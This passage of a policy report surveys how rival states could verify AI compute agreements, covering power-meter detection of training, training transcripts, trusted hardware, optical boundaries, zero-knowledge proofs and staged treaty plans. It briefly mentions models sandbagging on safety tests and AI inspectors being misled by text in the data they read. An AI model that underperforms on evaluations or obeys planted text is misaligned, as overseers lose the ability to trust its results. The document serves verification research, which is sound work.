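A large data centre would produce many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours, during which the chip ran inference for less than half an hour and was otherwise idle. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year takes about 8,000 chips, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that behave strangely together. Neither this experiment nor Gargiulo and Kulp's tested more than one chip, so it is unknown how well such a filter would work.

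A probe this close to the chip could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. Their own probe took ten million readings a second, but accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256. The parties could therefore agree on a slower probe, which would reveal less, though someone would still have to test how much it leaked.

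### Metering a whole data centre

A meter on the main power supply is less intrusive than thousands of probes. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. The technical notes *training vs inference* quote swings of up to 37.5 per cent of a facility's provisioned capacity within two seconds for training, compared with up to 9 per cent for inference.

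The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency loses it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from passive sonar. The method divides five minutes of readings into 16-second frames, finds which frequencies stand out in each, and looks for one that changes only slowly from frame to frame. In simulations, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs while raising false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

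Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work between pauses defeated the tracker. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the tracker still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. If large runs needed the same proportion of extra computation, the remaining 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example would achieve only as much as about 0.3 to 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training.

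These detection rates come from a computer model of a data centre, and nobody has yet confirmed them in a real one. The tracker also responds to other machinery with a similar rhythm. An operator with enough batteries could smooth the building's power use until no rhythm was left, and grid operators already want data centres to do some smoothing. A treaty that relied on such meters would therefore need rules on where batteries can be installed, or meters between the batteries and the chips.

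Cooling records could provide a rough check on the power readings, since almost all the electricity chips use becomes heat. But heat builds up and disperses too slowly for these records to show a one-second cycle. Both kinds of record show how busy a site is, but little about the model itself.

### Why a power total is a poor measure of computation

A power meter can help identify training, but it is much worse at measuring how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that it varied by a factor of about 25. The energy depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves, since multiplying zeros switches fewer circuits.

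If the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, it can estimate that each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and it has to accept the higher figure as honest. The operator can do the declared work at the lower figure and use the remaining 1.09 picojoules for hidden operations, which need as little as 0.51 picojoules each with 8-bit numbers. The energy difference therefore allows about two hidden operations for every declared one, but the chip also needs time for the hidden work, which lowers the limit.

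The table shows the maximum amount of hidden work that the meter could not rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at its full rated speed. Each row adds to the row above.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest possible hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed | 34% |
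| Hidden work costs at least as much as two tested pieces of a language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100 per cent because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case may be impossible to reach, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity in a real test. The lower figures depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet observe without trusting the operator's equipment. If the clock speed is unknown, running the declared work again still leaves a limit of about 100 per cent on hidden work.

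Even 5.9 per cent is a lot at a large site. If that figure for one chip held for 200,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the hidden work could reach 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. The verifier would do better to use the meter to look for training, and to calculate total computation from the chip inventory and checks on the declared jobs.

### Network traffic and limits on bandwidth

Chips that train one model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a model to answer questions can work in small groups that send out little more than text. Measuring traffic at network switches could show this difference, and the traffic's volume and timing would reveal the size of a job and which chips worked on it. Among the experiments above, only Rahman and Tajdari's recorded data traffic. Traffic made up two of its nine signals, so there is no accuracy figure for traffic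 alone.

Baker and colleagues describe a stronger method, in which devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Operators could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware. The devices would also have access to the most sensitive data in the building. Only a secure computer that released little more than a verdict could safely analyse that data, and the check would then belong to the content stage.

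The parties could restrict the network instead of watching it. *Mechanisms* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. If the group produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, it needs 0.4 megabytes a second, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second would not slow inference. But to train a model of 500 billion weights with other groups, the chips would have to send about a terabyte for each full update at two bytes per weight, which would take 28 hours. The group could still train by itself, but 128 chips at the usual speed would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

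Checking bandwidth limits reveals little about the operator's work, because inspectors need to see the cables and switches but not the code. *Mechanisms* considers the limits one of the more promising options and expects them to need only minor changes to existing technology. They reduce the operator's flexibility, since a restricted data centre cannot switch to training when demand for inference is low, and services that handle video would need a higher limit than those that handle text. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so the parties would have to keep testing whether the limit still worked.

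### What a FLOP total means

Even an exact FLOP total would not establish what a training run produced. From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. It counted integer operations as well as the floating-point operations that FLOP measures. An agreement that covered only floating-point operations would miss training with 8-bit integers, which an A100 can process at 624 trillion operations a second.

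A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as developers learn to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the threshold that corresponds to a constant level of capability after t years is:

new threshold = original threshold ÷ gᵗ

Nobody can measure this rate exactly, because it depends on the task and on which improvements count, so the table uses two assumed rates. At a threefold improvement each year, the computation needed for a given result halves about every seven and a half months. At sixfold, it halves in less than five months. The table also shows how many chips running at the usual speed could complete a run at the threshold within a year.

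| Time since agreement | Threefold a year | Chips needed | Sixfold a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 220 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 37 |

The fall in chip numbers matters most for verification. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a hidden site with 7,900 chips, but 37 would fit in an office. The accounts would also have to become more precise. After two years at the threefold rate, the 5 per cent remainder from the earlier example would be enough for about eleven runs at the lowered threshold. These figures ignore faster chips, which would further reduce the number of chips needed.

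Reinforcement learning makes both counting and classification harder. After the main training run, developers often have a model attempt many problems and adjust its weights according to how well it did. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use much of the computation. If an agreement counted only the updates, a developer could leave most of the work out of the total. A monitor would see long stretches of inference with occasional training, which resembles the diluted training that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier found hardest to detect. Honest laboratories could therefore appear to be cheating unless they declared this work and inspectors recorded what it looked like. The parties would also have to decide whether the total includes the computation used to train the starting model, especially if somebody else trained and published it.

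A training threshold also doesn't cover the longer reasoning at inference that Daley warns about. A model uses roughly two FLOP per active weight for each token it produces, so a model with 100 billion active weights would use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to reason for 10,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ for a million. Even the longer answer uses a tiny fraction of the computation in a training run, and it isn't counted in the training total. The accounts still limit how many such answers a state can produce, so they could support rules on mass use of a model even if they cannot detect a single dangerous answer.

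If developers spread one training run over several sites, each site might have an innocent-looking remainder. The slow, irregular exchange of data between distant sites could also weaken the common rhythm that the power tracker detects. Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to training in which the chips stay in step. Rahman and Tajdari describe a commercial version of the problem, in which a customer splits a run between cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. If each company can recognise training on its own chips and they all report to the same body, that body can add up the parts.

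### Replies to a weakening threshold, and their costs

The simplest reply is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Under an agreement requiring only declarations, lowering it adds paperwork and monitoring, and the parties could adopt a schedule in advance and review it against tests of new models. Under a ban, each reduction also forbids training that was legal the year before, including runs by smaller companies and universities. The states would have to agree on how fast efficiency is improving, though the best evidence may be inside laboratories with commercial reasons to hide it. If they expected efficiency to triple each year and it instead rose sixfold, the scheduled threshold would be four times too high after two years.

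Wider coverage would include reinforcement learning, smaller sites and the use of finished models. This would close the gaps, but it would also require more inspections, cause more false alarms and expose more commercial secrets to the monitors. *Mechanisms* considers inference difficult to monitor because the verifier has to know about every copy of a model. Its most promising suggestion is to secure a data centre so well that the weights cannot leave, and then monitor it closely. This would not help with models whose weights anyone can already download.

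States could also try to slow the improvements themselves. Baker and colleagues mention rules on making and acquiring AI hardware, and perhaps on computation-heavy experiments with new algorithms, but they describe this as costly. A limit on experiments could also block research that makes AI cheaper or safer. Inspectors would miss much of the work the limit was meant to stop, because an experiment of 10²² FLOP takes 128 chips a little over two days and the resulting idea may fit on a page.

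Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can last, so they would use verification to monitor the most advanced models. Governments could then understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. An agreement to declare large training runs suits this aim better than a permanent ban does. But the approach works only if the largest runs remain the first to produce dangerous capabilities, which reinforcement learning and longer reasoning make less certain.

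## The content stage: checking what a training run did

A power meter can show that a data centre was training a model, but not which data went into the model or what the model can do. To find out, a verifier has to test the developer's account of the run, including its code, data and weights.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save fingerprints of the models they train. The developer would keep a record of each run, and a verifier would later repeat small parts of the run to check whether the record explains the fingerprints.

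Developers spread a large model's weights over many chips, and each chip's share changes with every training step. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally pause the chip, copy its share of the weights to the developer's own storage and send the verifier only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the copy. The pauses would have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could prepare for them. Shavit suggests an average of one copy per chip every ten days. At that rate, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one hash.

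Shavit calls this record a training transcript. It contains the run's settings, the data in the order the chips used it, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights from different points in the run. The settings include the random seed, a short number that determines all the random choices in training.

Without the fingerprints, a developer could hand over an accurate record of a harmless run and not mention a second one. Under Shavit's plan, inspectors draw chips at random from the inventory, and the developer has to explain every fingerprint on them. This tests whether the developer's records are complete as well as correct, at least for chips the verifier knows about. It also means the developer has to keep records of even small runs, because an unexplained fingerprint could come from a run of any size.

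Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could cover the world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. They would check 232,000 chips a year out of ten million, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Epoch AI's production estimates suggest that the world's stock of chips may already have passed ten million. Raising the detection threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the number of checks to about a tenth.

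The plan needs chips with secure firmware, which many older chips lack. The firmware also has to find the weights in the chip's memory and recognise when a chip is doing something else, such as modelling the climate. Shavit had no reliable way to recognise these other uses, and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found one.

### One check, from saved weights to verdict

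Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that took 100,000 steps. Three months after the run, inspectors sample one of the chips it used. They confirm the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read a hash that the firmware saved. If the operator doesn't want inspectors in its building, it can send the server to a neutral site.

The developer says the hash comes from step 41,250 and gives the verifier hashes of the whole record. The record itself goes only into what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes. It then loads the checkpoint from step 41,200, trains for 50 steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the weights the chip saved.

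A match says little about the rest of the run, so the cluster also repeats other segments that the verifier chooses. If a segment starts at checkpoint i and lasts k steps, it passes when:

distance between the repeated weights and the recorded weights at step i + k < tolerance

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. If every segment passes, other programs in the cluster check whether the record complies with the agreement. They can add up the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material and measure how well the final model does on agreed tests. The cluster then reports whether the run passed.

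Repeating segments takes a lot of computing. The table assumes a model of 500 billion weights, with 12 bytes of stored data for each, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips running at the usual speed. If 1 per cent of segments are false, repeating 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, by the sampling formula used for inventories.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the record | Time to repeat one segment | Time to repeat 300 |
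|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 petabytes | 2.9 days | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 60 petabytes | 7 hours | 87 days |
| 1 | 600 petabytes | 42 minutes | 9 days |

A developer can make the check faster by saving more checkpoints, but the storage soon becomes expensive. If the developer could repeat its run exactly, it could store only hashes for most steps and recreate the weights when the verifier asked for them.

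### Why a repeated run does not match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them depends on the chip's design, its software and sometimes on which part of the chip finishes first. *Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who repeats an AI chip's work on an ordinary processor and finds a difference. The difference might come from cheating, but different hardware, or a different schedule on the same hardware, can also cause one by changing the order of addition. In training, each step starts from the results of the last,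 so small differences grow.

The tolerance allows for this. If it is too tight, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too loose, a dishonest one can depart from the record and still pass. Longer segments need a looser tolerance because the differences have more time to grow, which is another reason to save checkpoints often.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the differences altogether by training models at higher precision than needed and rounding the intermediate results. Two chips that get 2.4301 and 2.4302 will usually both round to 2.43. Occasionally a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that two chips would round it differently, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical trained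 models. The larger model, GPT-2, had 117 million weights, so the model in the table above is more than 4,000 times as big. A frontier run also involves thousands of chips, and the way they combine their results affects the rounding.

Another approach is to record everything that affects the order of addition and copy that order on the auditor's machine. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, this means recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. During inference, only the last of these keeps changing. Cankaya wrote a proof-of-concept emulator for inference that reproduced the arithmetic of a model with four billion weights, but has not yet tried to make it fast.

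*OVIG* (2026) allows repeated training to differ slightly from the original, up to a limit set empirically. It is meant for customers who pay a company to train a model. The company commits to its checkpoints, a committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training, and the company gets paid only if all of them pass. But the customer publishes the starting model and the data, which a frontier developer would not do.

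Requiring an exact match would suit rival states better than allowing a tolerance, because it would leave them less to argue about. The method would first have to work on far larger models, and developers would have to accept some limits on how they run their chips.

### Could a developer fake the record?

Repeating a segment shows that the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it does not prove that the developer's chips did that computation. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning" as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model, but other researchers then constructed false records that passed the test.

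Shavit's version is harder. A developer that breaks a treaty knows the true record and can use it to build a false one, whereas a thief who claims someone else's model doesn't know how its owner trained it. A state may also be willing to use more computing power on the false record than it used on the run. A false record could be accurate in almost every segment, so random sampling would probably miss the part that was wrong.

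Shavit suggests several defences. The developer could commit to its settings and data before the run starts, when it cannot know which weights the chips will save. Every run could start from random weights generated by a declared seed, so that the developer could not present the end of a long run as a short one. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the developer would commit to its record without knowing how the verifiers would examine it.

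Committing to the data in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during the run. Shavit mentions this only briefly, but the gap has grown as developers do more reinforcement learning. Developers could still commit to the problems and to the program that scores the answers.

Nobody has yet shown that a false record would be too expensive to make. Baker and colleagues list testing for data and code designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates proofs of training as needing more research and development.

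A verifier could instead rely on a record signed during training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a scheme in which the verifier checks that the signatures came from a known program, that the training method in the record matches the one the developer declared, and that the record contains a digest of the final weights. In one version, the verifier has to trust the hardware that produces the signatures. The other version uses zero-knowledge proofs, which remove the need to trust that hardware but require far more computing.

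### Trusting the chip

The most direct way to check a run is to get evidence from the AI chips themselves. Some chips can already create a trusted execution environment, a protected area where code and data stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran there. Baker and colleagues think security features like these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they are closest to the computation.

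As with a location check, the operator might extract the chip's secret key and forge the statement. The verifier also has to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it, which may be in the rival's country or under its influence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

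Rival states may never agree on a chip that both can trust. According to Cankaya's working paper, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip during manufacture without adding any circuits, a change that would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues report that a 2026 survey of ways to check hardware concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

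In response, Shavit proposes publishing the designs of the security components and inspecting a sample of chips for damage, since most physical attacks leave traces. Published designs would help, but somebody still has to show that the chip in the server matches the design, and Baker and colleagues list that as an open problem too. The objection is therefore very strong for AI chips, which have billions of parts, and weaker for a device that only computes hashes.

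### Vetted devices beside the chip

The parties could leave the AI chips untrusted and rely on network taps, the vetted devices that intercept traffic between chips. A more ambitious option, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip inside an enclosure that detects tampering and can destroy the chip in response. The processor can save copies of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to.

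Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the taps, the software to analyse their data and the tamper-proof enclosures as work to be done. They expected that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could get around both on-chip features and external devices.

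A device that can disconnect chips can enforce an agreement as well as verify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals under which a large training run could start only if every party signed its approval. That would stop a forbidden run before it produced a model, but it would also let a rival block a permitted one. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with such tools and want several parties to approve any enforcement action. States would probably accept a device that only keeps records much sooner than one that can also disconnect chips.

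Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway for hashing a data centre's outside traffic. It only records the traffic, and it needs no processor that both sides trust. A sender can fill some fields in network messages with almost anything, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It also evens out the timing of messages. Together, these steps leave a dishonest operator few places to hide a message. The gateway makes it hard to send out the results of a secret computation, though it cannot stop the computation itself, and guards would have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but no working device, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

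### A data centre that both sides secure

Harack and colleagues propose doing the difficult computing in a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres would collect evidence, and the verified centre would analyse it without revealing it to either side. This centre would do the job of Shavit's trusted cluster on a larger scale.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss and that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work. But nobody has built such a verification system, and *Mechanisms* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

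Securing one building is easier than securing hundreds. Inspectors from both sides could watch its construction, test its equipment and guard it together. But if it were separate from the developers' sites, the developers would have to send it weights and training data, probably in encrypted form. A centre that processed samples from every leading laboratory would also be a very attractive target for spies.

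### Separating the two sides with glass

In June 2026 Naci Cankaya proposed a way to avoid sharing either chips or a data centre. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, each side trusts only its own computers, which communicate with the other side's through optical fibre. The parts that both sides have to trust are simple enough to inspect. A splitter, for example, is made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of two, and it has no circuits in which anyone could hide a program.

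The verifier's network taps hash the traffic of a group of AI servers, and the operator keeps the original data. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the taps send, and the operator can compute the same hashes to confirm that the taps sent nothing else.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and sends its choice through a one-way link. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters, supplied by the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation and checks it against the rules. A simple processor that its owner trusts keeps the operator's claimed answer and passes only the inputs to a fast AI chip. The fast chip never receives the claimed answer, so it can match that answer only by doing the computation correctly.

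The clusters then compare their verdicts. If the verdicts match, the result leaves through a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. If they differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check.

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea. The working paper cites CIVET, an American system that analysed a warhead's radiation and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. CIVET made only one narrow measurement, whereas the checks in the sealed room would require running large AI models and judging the results.

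The proposal is the most convincing answer so far to the objection to common chips, but it still requires a great deal of trust in walls, cables and inspectors. The operator has to let a rival's computer process its model weights and rely on the room to prevent leaks. The working paper acknowledges that even a few leaked bits could matter, and suggests that the room could be as small as three server racks, which would make extreme precautions affordable.

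Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has tested these targets on a complete prototype. Stock exchanges already use network taps on a large scale, but the specialised hardware that would remove hidden messages from the traffic does not exist yet.

The worked example is an inference request, which has a clear beginning and end. Training is harder to verify because thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data at every step. The boundary would have to surround the entire training cluster, or the taps would have to sample the much faster links inside it. Three racks would also be too few to repeat a training step. Some training methods let groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally. With these methods, a verifier might be able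 to repeat one group's share, but this is speculative for now.

The scheme also covers only known data centres. When a critic raised this in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of the proposal, Cankaya agreed and treated the problem as out of scope.

### Proof without inspection

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, would make the sealed room unnecessary. A developer could prove that some set of weights matches a published hash and produces a given answer to a given question. The verifier would check the proof and learn nothing else about the weights.

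The difficulty is that producing a proof takes far longer than the computation itself. Cankaya's working paper cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The same chip could process those tokens in under half a second at 40 per cent of its rated speed, so the proof took about 1,900 times as long.

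That may be practical for spot checks of inference, since one A100 could produce 300 such proofs in under three days. But if the same ratio applied to training, proving a single step of the example run would occupy 1,000 chips for about 55 days. The ratio may be lower for bigger models, because zkLLM's proving time grew more slowly than model size. Cankaya cites a survey suggesting that specialised hardware could make proofs 10 to 100 times faster.

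Rounding could push the amount of computation needed back up. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use decimals and round them in a particular order. To prove exactly what a chip did, the proof has to reproduce that rounding, and nobody yet knows how much computation this would add. Standard proof systems also hide the model's weights but not its architecture, meaning how its layers fit together. Newer ones can hide the architecture of some simpler models.

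| Design | What both sides have to trust | Where the secrets go | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The designer and maker of every chip | They stay on the developer's chips | Some features are on sale, but may not withstand a state |
| Taps and FlexHEG devices | Jointly vetted devices and their enclosures | Into the devices or a nearby secure computer | Designs, with major parts still to be developed |
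| Jointly secured data centre | The building, its equipment and its guards | To the joint centre | A proposal needing years of work |
| Optical boundary | Simple optical parts, walls and inspectors | To a sealed room on the developer's site | A working paper, mainly about inference |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the program being proved | They stay on the developer's machines | Demonstrated for inference, far too slow for large training runs |

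### What a verdict still gives away

Even a system that releases only hashes and verdicts leaks some information. If the taps produce a hash for every fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes shows how busy the data centre is. A public list of which hashes belong to which kind of file would help the verifier choose what to examine, but it would reveal more about the operator's work.

Failures can also leak information. A machine in the sealed room could be rigged to give a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement would send one bit to the outside. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate once such failures reach a set limit, which has to allow for accidental faults.

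Several verdicts together can reveal more than any one of them. If a verifier can repeatedly choose a threshold and ask whether a model's test score is above it, the verifier can halve the range each time and find the score to within a thousandth of the scale in ten questions. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the questions in advance or limit their number.

Checking that training data contains no instructions for making nerve agents means searching trillions of words, and a human inspector who did this would see far too many of the developer's secrets. An AI inspector could read the data inside the sealed room and return only a verdict, as in *Agentic Witnessing*. Cankaya's working paper mentions an early AI inspector, built on Anthropic's Claude, that uses readings from the chips to tell training from inference. Such inspectors make mistakes, and text in the data they read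 could mislead them. A treaty would need people to review their alarms, and those people would see some of the secrets.

### Checking tests of the finished model

An agreement might also require a model to pass safety tests before anyone uses it widely. *Mechanisms* identifies three difficulties: the verifier has to know it is testing the right model, the test has to be secure for both sides, and it has to measure what matters.

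Hashes can largely solve the problem of identity. The final checkpoint in the training record, the model in the test and the model that serves customers should all have the same weights and therefore the same hash. The verifier then has to confirm that the servers run those weights, either with a trusted execution environment or by recomputing a sample of their answers. The developer would also have to commit to the software around the model, which can make it much more capable by letting it search the web, use tools or work in stages.

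The developer wants to protect the weights, and the verifier wants to keep its questions secret because a developer that knew them could train the model to give reassuring answers. Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation in August 2026 dealt with this problem, but among partners who trusted each other far more than rival states would.

The hardest part is knowing whether the test measures what matters. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could, as an open problem. Shavit suggests letting the verifier train the model further on the task before measuring it, which can bring out abilities that do not show up in an ordinary test. This makes the test more expensive, and a low score still shows only that these testers did not find the ability with these methods.

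Because people can copy a finished model, the verifier could also test checkpoints during the run. If a run lasts 100 days and a check takes nine, the verifier could report on the first half with about 40 days left to stop the run.

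## Proposed sequences and the conditions for moving to the next stage

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a state let them in, but nobody has yet built a system that lets one state check the content of a rival's frontier training run. A staged agreement therefore needs a plan for where to begin and a rule for when to move to the next stage.

### Where the published plans begin

Scher and colleagues want an international halt but do not expect governments to accept one soon, so Appendix C of their draft builds up to it in six stages. The parties begin with limited declarations. They move on to yearly confidential disclosures and notice of large training runs, then to limits that they test, and finally to the full agreement. The parties would thus report on how they use chips before the full system for tracking chips was in place. This order would give politicians something to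 sign sooner, but at first each side could hardly check whether the other's notices were complete. If the sequence started with chip production and inventory, the verifier would have a chip total to compare the notices with.

Baker advises states to start with an incomplete system that they can extend quickly. For example, inspectors might first count chips in a few large data centres, under an agreement that already allows them to install power meters later. Some states would refuse to sign such an agreement, because they would be granting the later powers before seeing how inspectors used the early ones.

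Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose three layers that would operate together. In the first, a permanent monitoring network would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export records, patterns of cloud use and readings volunteered by companies. In the second, inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a member state. In the third, an anomaly in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state would have to accuse a great power's ally. The plan draws on data about production, inventory and use from the start.

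The automatic trigger would need a high threshold, because inspectors could not treat every alarm as a suspected violation. In simulations, the power tracker described earlier raised false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods, or about three a day for each building.

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other authors. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The approaches group methods by how they produce evidence, so each can apply at more than one of the four stages. For example, a cryptographic proof could support a sealed inventory or a claim about a training run. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and call for more research, testing and contact with governments and industry before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

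Two other plans start from institutions that already exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors check exported chips, but not chip factories. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes beginning with accidents. A coordinating group and several technical subgroups would start work in phases, modelled on the US and Chinese militaries' talks on safety at sea. Their tasks would include reviewing incidents together, which does not require counting chips.

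### A test for moving on

A staged agreement should include a test for when the parties move to the next stage. Each new stage requires a state to expose more, and metering a rival's known data centres is of little use if the rival may have 100,000 chips elsewhere. The test protects both sides from taking on a later stage before the earlier one works. The parties should write it before the first inspection, when neither knows which of them loose wording will favour.

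The test needs an agreed error rate. Suppose inspectors must catch at least 90 per cent of violations of a certain size. The parties can measure this by planting violations: a host removes some chips from a hall, or lists chips that do not exist, and keeps a sealed record of what it did. If inspectors caught only 90 per cent of such violations, they would find all of n planted ones with this probability:

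chance of finding all n = 0.9ⁿ

If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations, the chance that they catch n test violations in a row is 0.9^n, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 29. So 29 successes in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true detection rate is above 90 per cent. If the parties allow one failure, they need 46 trials. They also need a limit on false alarms, since inspectors who flagged everything would never miss a violation. A joint team should choose the test violations, because a host could make them too easy in order to advance or nearly impossible in order to stall.

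Planted violations cannot measure how well a state can find a rival's secret data centre, because no state will build one as a test for its rival. The claim that outsiders can find a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of open sources, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and it does not establish the smallest site outsiders could find.

Every inventory will also have some unexplained discrepancies. The parties could cap the number of missing chips at the number that would take two years to finish a training run at the threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the speeds assumed earlier, that is about 4,000 chips. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because 4,000 missing chips are equally dangerous whether a state owns one million or ten million.

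Reciprocal steps are harder to define when one state owns many more chips than the other. If each state opens a data centre with 100,000 chips to inspection, a state that owns ten million has shown 1 per cent of its computing, and a state that owns one million has shown 10 per cent. If they open equal shares, the state with more chips has to reveal ten times as many. The two states would have to negotiate which rule to use. Whatever they chose, small alternating steps would limit what either side lost if the other stopped.

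Without a deadline, a state could stay at whichever stage suited it by raising one more technical doubt. The agreement could make the next stage start automatically on a fixed date unless a party named the part of the test that the other party had failed. A state that wanted to stop would then have to justify stopping. This rule would not restrain a state that was ready to break the agreement openly, as Russia was when it suspended New START.

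The parties also have to plan for the possibility that the talks fail. A state cannot take back a list of its data centres, but it can avoid handing over more than the current stage requires. Meter readings could stay on the host's premises while the verifier held only their hashes, and both sides could delete the raw data after a year. Sealed declarations would also help limit what a state discloses at each stage.

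A staged plan also has to specify what follows a failed check. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when the verifier detects a violation and leave open what response would deter violations. One option is to return to more frequent inventory inspections, which would keep the earlier stage working while the parties argued about the later one.

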